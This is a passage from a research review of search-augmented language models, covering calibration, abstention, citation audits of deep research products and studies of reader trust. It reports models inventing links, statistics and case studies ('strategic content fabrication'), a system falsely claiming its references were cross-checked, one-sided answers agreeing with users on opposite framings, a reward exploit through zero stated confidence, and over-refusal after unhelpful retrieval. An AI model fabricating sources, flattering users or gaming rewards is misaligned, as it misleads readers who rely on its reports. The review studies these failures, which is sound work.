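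In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of unhelpful passages more directly. They first gave four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters ordinary search results from Wikipedia. Each model's average ECE over four question sets was above 0.4. They then gave two of the models a passage containing the correct answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages.

The models' average confidence rose when the added passages were irrelevant, or were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. This rise was unjustified, because the evidence for the answer hadn't changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models become falsely certain when they have more text. The experiment can't rule out that the useful passage may instead stand out more beside useless ones.

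Adding passages that supported a wrong answer damaged calibration the most. The models' average confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone, although the conflict between sources should have lowered it. They tended to pick one side and state their answer as if the sources agreed.

### When models decline to answer

Search also affects whether a model answers at all. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable as worded. Some were about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The researchers matched these with similar answerable questions. They counted plain refusals, expressions of uncertainty and requests for clarification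 as abstention.

With a search engine for Wikipedia, the models answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5%. They abstained on 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. The paper describes these changes in relative terms, as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, but the differences are about 13 and 7 percentage points.

Much of the loss came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by an average of only 2.5 points. So search did far more good than harm for most of the models on this test. Abstention on the ambiguous questions was poor even without search, at 27.7%.

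As Xie and colleagues gradually raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at about seven searches, but it abstained less and less often on unanswerable ones.

Whether a model abstains seems to depend heavily on what the search returns. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. When all the sorted documents for a question seemed to support an answer, six models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. When all of them indicated that there was no answer, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. Documents of the second kind made up only 13% to 22% of what the search returned, since people mostly write about what is known. For example, a page on tiger reproduction is unlikely to mention that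 tigers don't lay eggs.

Google researchers found a similar problem in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They called a set of documents sufficient if it contained enough information for a definite answer. Their small Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Larger models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, used sufficient documents well, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the documents were insufficient. As a remedy, the researchers decided when a model should abstain by combining its confidence with a separate judgment of whether the documents were sufficient.

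Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found that retrieval can instead make a model refuse too often. They gave Qwen2.5-7B ten passages that resembled the question in topic and wording but didn't contain the answer. The model then refused 35.5% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with none when it had no passages. When one of the ten passages contained the answer, the refusal rate returned to zero.

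These findings are compatible if models rely on the retrieved passages to judge whether a question is answerable, as well as to answer it. Such a model answers a question that has no answer when pages about tigers and eggs seem to contain one, and it may refuse a question whose answer it remembers when none of the ten passages contains an answer.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to train the model to refuse at the right times. One method, R-tuning, uses questions without passages and sets the target to "I don't know" when the model cannot answer from memory. Another adds unhelpful passages to this training so that the model learns to use its memory instead. A third mixes useful and unhelpful passages and always sets the correct answer as the target. In the table, a good response is either a correct answer or a refusal of a question that the model could not answer from memory.

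| Training | Known answers refused, ten unhelpful passages (%) | Good responses, ten unhelpful passages (%) | Good responses, one useful passage in ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 29.0 | 86.3 |
| R-tuning | 67.8 | 45.7 | 83.0 |
| Refusal training with unhelpful passages | 27.0 | 62.0 | 78.7 |
| Correct answers with mixed passages | 0.0 | 43.0 | 82.0 |

Refusal training with unhelpful passages worked best when the search had failed, more than doubling the share of good responses. But when a useful passage was present, the trained model still refused 23% of the questions and did worse than the untrained model. Because this training can make a model worse at using good search results, a developer would need to know how often the search fails before choosing between the two models.

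### Penalties for wrong answers

Models also guess because ordinary accuracy scoring rewards it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proposes countering this by stating the penalty for a mistake in the prompt.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

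p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points, and 90% means 9. At the 90% threshold, a model that is 80% sure should decline, because it would lose a full point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1). A threshold of zero gives ordinary accuracy scoring.

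Kalai and colleagues tried such instructions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The researchers supplied no documents, so unhelpful passages can't explain this overconfidence.

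They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered scores under ordinary scoring because it removed some right answers along with the wrong ones, so a developer who compared models only by accuracy would have rejected the method. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

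### Rewards for accurate confidence

Xuan and colleagues changed the reward in search training so that stated confidence counts. In their margin-separated calibration reward, the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

R = 1 + β₁ · (1 − (1 − q)²), if the answer is right
R = −β₂ · q², if the answer is wrong

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how strongly confidence affects the reward. If both are set to 1, for example, a right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 + (1 − 0.01) = 1.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.04 at 20% confidence. The original *Search-R1* reward would be 1 for the right answer and 0 for both wrong ones, whatever the confidence.

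The formula implies that honesty is the best policy only if the two weights are equal. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

This equals *p* when the weights are equal. If β₁ were twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best by reporting 67% confidence.

The "margin" in the name is the gap between the reward for a right answer, which is at least 1, and the reward for a wrong one, which is at most 0. An earlier method subtracts the squared error in the Brier score from the ordinary reward. With zero confidence, a right answer then earns 0, the same as a wrong one, so a model can avoid a negative reward by writing any answer and reporting zero confidence in it. Xuan and colleagues saw signs of this. With the earlier reward, the 3-billion-weight model's ECE on Natural Questions was just 0.091, but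 its accuracy was 22.3%, about half of what ordinary search training achieved.

The next table compares ordinary search training with the margin-separated reward. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which the researchers did not use in training.

| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 43.1 → 45.5 | 0.528 → 0.303 |
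| Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQA Verified | 34.8 → 36.6 | 0.610 → 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 61.1 → 69.3 | 0.363 → 0.238 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA Verified | 40.7 → 40.9 | 0.441 → 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B, Natural Questions | 45.7 → 45.5 | 0.452 → 0.272 |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA Verified | 42.2 → 41.8 | 0.287 → 0.106 |

The paper's headline reduction in calibration error, up to 68%, is the smallest model's result on SimpleQA Verified. On Natural Questions, the error fell by 34% to 43%. Accuracy hardly changed or improved. On SimpleQA Verified, the smallest model's AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.763, which means that its confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the improvement didn't come only from lowering every confidence score.

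The reward still doesn't teach a model to abstain. With equal weights of 1 and honest confidence, the expected reward for an answer is *p*(1 + *p*), which is positive even for a wild guess. The model therefore keeps guessing but labels its guesses as doubtful. This helps the reader, and software could hide any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, such as Kalai's *t*.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, also called *NOVA*, trains the model to judge the retrieved passages before it states a confidence. They fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 of its own responses, chosen because it had judged the passages correctly and given a confidence that suited the outcome. Under the training rules, the model should ignore irrelevant passages, and it should fall back on its own memory, with whatever confidence that deserves, when no passage helps or the passages contradict each other. This is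 nearly the opposite of the training on altered documents, which teaches a model to set its memory aside.

Averaged over four models and four sets of questions, the ECE fell by about 0.11. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 0.411 to 0.266. Training that model on only the answers and confidence scores, without the judgments about passages, lowered it only to 0.353. This suggests the judgments helped, though an ECE of 0.266 is still poor.

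### Whether search makes overconfidence inevitable

Xuan and colleagues argue that search inherently predisposes models to overconfidence, citing earlier tests in which search agents were less well calibrated than models without tools. But calibration depends heavily on what the search finds. Zhou and colleagues estimated a Llama model's confidence by asking it each question 16 times and measuring how often its answers agreed. On one set of English questions, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten unhelpful passages, and 0.026 when one of the ten was useful.

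Xuan and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. When they replaced a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with live web search, the accuracy of the 3-billion-weight model with ordinary search training rose from 34.8% to 76.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and its ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.213 without any new training. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96% with the old Wikipedia and 97% with the web. Its confidence barely changed when the source improved, so its calibration depended mostly on the quality of the search engine.

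Instructions also help models abstain on unanswerable questions. Xie and colleagues tested three prompts, including one that told the model to consider abstaining, on six models. The prompts raised abstention on these questions from 50.2% to between 60% and 63%, and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by less than 2 points. This gain in abstention is larger than the average loss from search. Reinforcement learning can also harm calibration without search. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

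These findings suggest that overconfidence is a common result of how developers train and score search agents, and that developers can reduce it. It is unknown how well the remedies work on the strongest models, because Xuan's and Liu's teams trained models of 3 to 8 billion weights and Kale's figures for commercial models are too inconsistent to settle the question. None of these experiments measured the confidence of a model trained on altered documents, which would be the most direct test of deference.

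The questions were also short and factual, each with one reference answer and one confidence score. A research report may contain a hundred claims and express confidence without percentages, through words such as "established" or "suggests" and the citations attached to each claim. Applying the margin-separated reward to such a report would require some way to decide which claims are right and how much confidence the wording conveys.

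## Audits of citations in deployed research systems

To judge the claims in a long research report, a reader mainly has the links beside them. Several teams have audited these links by collecting reports from deployed products and checking whether each cited page exists and supports its claim. Many of the products are deep research systems, which search the web many times before writing a report.

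An audit scores a whole product. The model's training affects the score, but so do the search engine, the prompts and the software that formats the links, and companies rarely publish the details. Audits can therefore measure how often citations fail in use, but they can't isolate the effect of training a model to defer to its sources. Most of the commercial products below date from 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released several generations of models since, so the scores are not a guide to current products.

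### Links to pages that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 links from reports that ten commercial systems wrote on the 100 research tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

A dead link may be invented, or it may point to a page that has since disappeared. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that 25% of web pages from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible. To tell these cases apart, their software requested each page and, if the request failed, looked up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link as expired if the archive had a copy from any date, and as invented if it had none. The table shows seven of the ten systems.

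| System | Links tested | Invented (%) | Expired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

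Models without search produce far more invalid links. In an earlier audit of medical answers, which Rao and colleagues also cite, only 40% to 70% of the links from such models were valid. Search seems to prevent most invented links, but not all.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research systems invent links more often than ordinary search systems (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the deep research links, and OpenAI's deep research system had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary systems. The evidence for a problem with Google's product is stronger, since Gemini 2.5 Pro invented links almost three times as often in deep research mode as with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that a system that summarizes in several steps may blend the addresses of retrieved pages, and that OpenAI may restrict its system to pages it has opened, but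 they could not check either idea from outside. A system like the one Tay described, in which the model writes only an identifier and software fills in the reference, would not have this problem.

The rates could be too high or too low. The archive has gaps, so a real page that it never saved counts as invented once it disappears. But some websites return a generic page instead of an error for a made-up address, so the link counts as working. The model can also name a real article but get part of its address wrong, so the source can be real even when the address is invented.

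The zeros in the last column also have more than one possible explanation. Four of OpenAI's search models gave dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of those links. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models wrote the addresses without relying on search results. The zeros could also be an artifact. For example, if a product adds a tracking tag to every link, the archive may have the page but not the tagged address.

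A second part of the study covers 168,021 links from questions in 32 academic fields. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the software took the links from records of search results rather than from the citations in the answers. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question. The dead-link rates probably reflect out-of-date search indexes more than what models cite.

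Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a small program that a model can use to check its links before finishing an answer. On 435 questions, it cut dead links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the detailed results still class 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as likely invented. The program also needs a capable model. GPT-5 nano kept proposing links the program had already flagged, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

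A model told that a link is dead can find the right page, drop the claim, or attach some other working page on the same topic. The last option improves the score but makes the error harder to notice. The experiment measured only whether links worked, so it can't show how often the models did this.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked what the cited pages contain. They put 303 questions to nine public search and deep research systems. Of the questions, 168 were about contested public issues and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results are as of August 2025.

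Their software splits each answer into statements and builds two tables, with a row for every statement and a column for every source that the answer lists. A cell in the citation table *C* is 1 if the statement cites the source. A cell in the support table *F* is 1 if GPT-5, acting as judge, finds that the source's text supports the statement. All other cells are 0. Two scores follow:

citation accuracy = Σ(C · F) / ΣC
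citation thoroughness = Σ(C · F) / ΣF

Accuracy is the share of an answer's citations that are correct, and thoroughness is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes. In the paper's example, an answer makes seven citations, four of them correct, and ten correct citations were possible from its sources. Its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. A statement counts as unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it, whether or not the answer cites them.

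| System | Citation accuracy (%) | Unsupported statements (%) | One-sided answers (%) | Overconfident answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1 | 12.5 | 54.7 | 15.2 |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3 | 74.6 | 63.1 | 19.6 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0 | 97.5 | 63.1 | 5.6 |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3 | 53.6 | 80.1 | 11.2 |
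| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 31.4 | 58.9 | 69.7 | 16.4 |

GPT-5's citations were correct more than twice as often in deep research mode as with ordinary search, so the system around a model can matter a great deal. Some of the other figures need caution. The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. The highest rates of unsupported statements are also hard to believe. Perplexity's answers averaged about six citations, and the accuracy score implies that three or four of them were correct. But if 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source, a typical answer contained no supported relevant statement. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the correct citations were attached to introductions and closing remarks, which the measure of unsupported statements excludes.

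The last two columns cover only the contested issues. An answer is one-sided if it lacks either statements for or statements against, and overconfident if it is one-sided and also gets the top score on a five-point scale of confident language. The questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Someone who asks this is requesting one side, so a one-sided answer is partly what the user asked for. But Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also show that GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, agreeing with the user each time.

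This is overconfident citation at the level of the whole answer, even if every citation in such an answer is accurate, and checking individual links would not reveal it. Cautious wording doesn't fix it either. Perplexity's ordinary search used very confident language in over 90% of its answers and was one-sided in 83%. Its deep research mode was overconfident by this measure only 5.6% of the time, but it was still one-sided 63% of the time.

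A few months earlier, Du and colleagues had run a similar check on their own 100 tasks, written by senior specialists, half in Chinese and half in English. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted each statement with its link, merged repeated facts and checked whether the linked page supported the statement. Citation accuracy was 90.2% for Perplexity's deep research system, 83.6% for Grok's, 81.4% for Gemini's and 78.0% for OpenAI's. Accuracy had little to do with the number of supported citations, which averaged 111 per report for Gemini, 31 for Perplexity and 8 for Grok.

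### Why the scores disagree

Perplexity's deep research system scored 90.2% in the spring audit, the highest of four systems, and 58.0% in the August audit, behind GPT-5, YouChat and Copilot. The product may have changed between the audits, which also used different questions and methods. The differences in method can move a score by many points even if the product stays the same.

Measured citation accuracy depends heavily on how the judge splits sentences into claims. Suppose a report says that Harrow Bridge cost £2 million [1] and opened in 1931 [2], and each source confirms only its own half. If the judge treats the sentence as two claims with one citation each, both citations are correct. If it treats the sentence as one claim with two citations, neither source supports the whole claim, and both citations can be marked wrong. Both audits used a language model to do the splitting.

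The results also depend on which links are counted. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of pages that their software could not open, which would include any invented links. If Du and colleagues' 81.4% for Gemini also covered only pages that opened, and 13.3% of its links were invented, only about 71% of its citations pointed to a real page that supported the claim.

Neither accuracy score penalizes claims that have no citation. A report with one good citation and fifty uncited claims would score 100%. Citation recall accounts for uncited claims by measuring the share of claims needing a citation that have an adequate one. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested AI-Q, an open research system from Nvidia, and found citation accuracy of 87.6% and citation recall of 64.5% on the same 50 questions.

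The judges differ in reliability. In a test on 100 statements, Du and colleagues' judge agreed with 96% of the human "supported" decisions and 92% of the "not supported" ones. Errors of that size would shift a score near 90% by only about 3 points. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between their judge and human annotators, which would mean roughly 81% agreement if half of the statements they checked were supported. With errors equally likely in both directions, a system whose true accuracy was 90% would then score about 75%. The judge's errors alone could explain nearly half of the gap in Perplexity's scores.

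The wording of a request affects measured citation accuracy, even with the same judge and topics. For *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at the phone maker OPPO had experts rewrite Du's tasks as longer and stricter assignments, then ran the same citation check. Gemini's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 57.1%, and OpenAI's from 78.0% to 66.0%. The products may have changed in the months between the tests, but drops this large make it doubtful that any system has a single citation accuracy.

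These differences also make it hard to measure progress. Rao and colleagues describe a 2023 audit in which Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in answers from four early AI search engines. In 2026, Hirsch and colleagues tested three open systems, which scored 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% on citation recall, a similar measure. These systems' reports were much longer and more ambitious than the 2023 answers, so the comparison doesn't show that citations got worse, but it also doesn't suggest that the problem is solved.

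### Where in the system the error enters

Many research systems divide the work among several agents, which are separate runs of one or more language models. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Facts and citations can get lost or altered at each handover. Hirsch and colleagues examined AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026. Because these systems are open, the team could record every agent's inputs and outputs.

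They tested each sentence only against the input of the agent that wrote it. Suppose the researcher's notes say that Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 [2] and cost £2 million [5], and add without a citation that it is the longest bridge in the county. The test, which another language model carries out, goes through these steps:

1. Find the passages in the input that support the sentence. If the orchestrator wrote that the bridge cost £3 million, there are none, and the error is a hallucination.
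2. Remove the passages without citations. If the orchestrator repeated that the bridge is the longest in the county, no support remains, and the error is reliance on uncited input.
3. Check whether the sentence has citations of its own. If it gives the opening date without [2], the error is uncited output.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations also appear beside the sentence. If it gives both the date and the cost but cites only [2], the error is insufficient citations.

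To trace an incorrect sentence in the final report, the researchers first check whether the orchestrator made a mistake on it. If so, they attribute the error to the orchestrator and stop. Otherwise, they move back to the agent that supplied the passage and repeat the check.

| System | Citation recall (%) | Errors blamed on the orchestrator (%) | Hallucinations among final errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
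| AI-Q | 58.7 | 84.7 | 31 |
| MS-Agent | 28.5 | 52.6 | 11 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 100 | 95 |

Agents that condensed a single document made few mistakes. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the searcher's extracts from single pages were wrong, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in which it summarized all the results of a search. The researcher, which also combined sources, got 70.8% wrong. Hirsch and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to weaker models in these roles. Still, the same searcher did far worse when it combined documents than when it copied from one, which suggests that synthesis itself is prone to error.

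The orchestrator in AI-Q made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sentences, but the audit attributed 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to it. This is partly because the audit traces each error backward and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invented a cost and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the audit attributes the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors for which the orchestrator made the last mistake, and fixing the orchestrator alone might expose more errors from the researcher.

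The kind of error seems to depend on the model. AI-Q and MS-Agent ran their orchestrators on strong models, and most of their errors were lost or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited the numbers of its own internal notes instead of the sources. TrajectoryKit, which used a small open model throughout, repeatedly cited real sources for precise statistics it had invented. A citation audit catches these inventions, but a general quality score may miss them, since TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's.

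The automatic test's labels are approximate. When it assigned one of six labels to each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, it agreed with human annotators 76% of the time.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two small changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70%, though this gain is uncertain because the standard errors are three to four points. The share of citations that were correct also rose, from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. Overall quality stayed the same. Neither change alters the model's weights, so a developer can improve citations somewhat without training the model to defer more to retrieved sources.

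### Invention to fill out a report

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues classified the mistakes that deep research systems make. They used five language models to describe failures in about 1,000 reports, and human experts helped sort the descriptions into 14 types. The most common type, at 18.95% of failures, was what the researchers call strategic content fabrication, in which a system produces plausible but unfounded methods, data or case studies that imitate scholarly work. The next most common, at 16.30%, was failing to gather enough outside information.

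The first figure means that about one in five of the recorded failures was an invention, not that one in five reports or claims was invented. The researchers checked an automatic classifier against experts and found good agreement, but only on whether a failure concerned reasoning, retrieval or writing, not on which of the 14 types it was.

In one example, the model Kimi K2 had to compare the philosophies of three investors. It wrote that the family fund of one, Duan Yongping, had earned an audited 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. Such returns are generally not public, so the researchers judged the number to be probably invented. In another, Perplexity's system had to review 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors using statistics from bibliographic databases. It could not access the databases but still filled all 11 chapters it had planned. A third report, on AI in psychotherapy, listed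 24 references and included a statement that all had been cross-checked, but some of the links led to database entries that did not exist.

The assignments encouraged fabrication. One of Du's tasks was originally a single question about how the desire for firm answers affects belief in misinformation. The rewritten version required a paper of at least 6,000 words, with methodology and results sections and at least 30 peer-reviewed references. Other tasks required interviews with experts, which a system that only searches and writes cannot conduct. The honest response is to deliver what is possible and list what is missing. A system that has learned to satisfy every item on a checklist may instead fabricate the missing part, much as a model that gets no credit for "I don't know" learns to guess.

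This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers inferred the causes from finished reports, and nobody gave the same system the same task with and without the demanding format on the same day. The fall in citation accuracy under the stricter assignments fits the explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that harder questions have fewer good sources. Impossible requests were common in this test, so invention was probably more common than in everyday use.

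### Citations added after the answer

All these audits compare a finished sentence with a page, so they can't detect whether the model made a claim from memory and then added a source, which Wallat and colleagues tested for and called post-rationalization. If the page almost supports the claim, the audit records an unsupported citation but not its cause. TrajectoryKit cites sources for precise statistics they don't contain, as one would expect if the model wrote the claim first and added the citation later, though careless reading could produce the same error.

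Even Hirsch's team, which had a full record of every agent's input, tested only whether the input supported the sentence. An auditor could repeat Wallat's altered-document test on an open system, but not on a commercial product that fetches its own pages from the live web.

Some systems are designed to add citations after writing the answer, and this doesn't necessarily produce worse support. In a comparison by Saxena and colleagues (2025), summarized by Rao and colleagues, human evaluators found hallucination rates of 41% when the model cited as it wrote and 37% when it added citations later. However, citations added later don't show what the model based its answer on.

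One remedy is to have the model label claims that rest on its own knowledge instead of attaching a loosely matching page. The models Li and colleagues trained, described earlier, similarly labeled short answers that came from the passage. In a long report, a label such as "from general knowledge, not checked" would show readers which sentences to verify. The labels would need testing, because a model may be no better at identifying where a claim came from than at citing it. Using Wallat's method, a tester could change a fact in the document. If a claim labeled as coming from that fact stays the same, the label is wrong.

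Current scores give developers little reason to have models label claims that lack links. Du's citation accuracy excludes these claims, even when the model labels them honestly, and citation recall counts one as a failure if the judge marks it as needing a source. Training a system to raise its citation recall would therefore teach it to drop such claims or find links for them, which also discourages conclusions that no source has stated.

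## Studies of how readers and raters respond to citations

An ordinary reader, unlike an auditor, may open none of the cited pages and still believe an answer more because it has links. Researchers have tested this by showing people answers with and without citations and measuring their trust in the answers or their reliance on them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. Greater trust or reliance is an improvement only if the answer is right.

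### Citations that support nothing

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Depending on the participant's group, each answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers such as [1] that revealed a web address when hovered over. For some participants, the addresses came from a Google search for the text of the answer. Others saw random addresses from searches for earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

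Ding and colleagues found that average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After they adjusted for age, education and similar factors, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with valid ones.

They conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random. But in these figures, random citations score only about 0.13 points higher than no citations, and the paper doesn't test that difference. Judging by the number and spread of the ratings, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 points either way, so the true difference could be zero. The real margin is probably wider, because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

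Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, provide stronger evidence from 4,927 US adults. They used answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. For seven of the questions, they sometimes replaced one reference with a broken link or an irrelevant page. This lowered trust by 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Even at the edge of the margin of error, the drop was only about half the gain from including references. However, they never replaced more than one reference in an answer, so people might still notice if all of them were bad.

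These effects are small and depend on the type of question. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that naming sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. Participants largely ignored the sources when the question was subjective.

### Readers who check

Participants in Ding's experiment looked at a web address for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. They tended to trust the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. Their doubts may have come before the checking, since they chose when to check and people are more likely to check an answer they already doubt. Ding and colleagues predicted the result for this reason, from a theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. To measure the effect of checking itself, they would have had to pick at random who checked which answers.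 Participants also saw only the address of the page, so they could notice an irrelevant source but not a relevant page that fails to support the claim.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did control which answers had sources. They asked 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and showed them a model's answers. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, and some with three links to real, relevant pages. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with the model's.

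| Model's answer | Agreed without sources (%) | Agreed with sources (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no explanation | 67.2 | 73.4 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2 | 79.9 |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8 | 76.9 |

Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to accept both. The effect of sources is the best evidence that citations help readers find errors. People opened a source for about 28% of the wrong answers that had sources but no explanation. If those cases account for the whole 10-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers, then about a third of the time, opening a source led people to reject a wrong answer they would otherwise have accepted.

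Most people still accepted the wrong answers. When the model was wrong and gave no explanation, sources also raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most of those answers were wrong too. The researchers had checked that the sources were relevant and tended to be accurate, so a reader who opened one had a fair chance of finding the right answer. Many citations in deployed systems don't meet that standard.

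People open sources much less often in everyday searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that only about 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a cited source. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the overviews in April, after the searches. Someone looking up a quick fact also has less reason to check than someone reading a research report. But even in Kim's experiment, where people were paid to answer hard questions, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

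Citations can be useful even if few readers open them. One reader who finds an error can report it, and an editor or a program can check every link before publication. If an answer has no citations, anyone checking it has to find the sources themselves.

Showing the evidence beside the claim might help more readers notice errors. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data-analysis chatbot whose citations open a small window with the steps and results behind a claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. Results were less encouraging in *PaperTrail* (2026), which tested an interface that matches claims in answers about research papers to their evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it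 did not change significantly. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

### Votes for answers with more citations

In most of these experiments, people judged one answer at a time. AI developers often ask people to compare two answers instead, because the results are useful for training. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on a public website over seven weeks. Users asked whatever they liked, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred.

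The researchers analyzed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into scores. In simplified form, the odds that answer A beats answer B are

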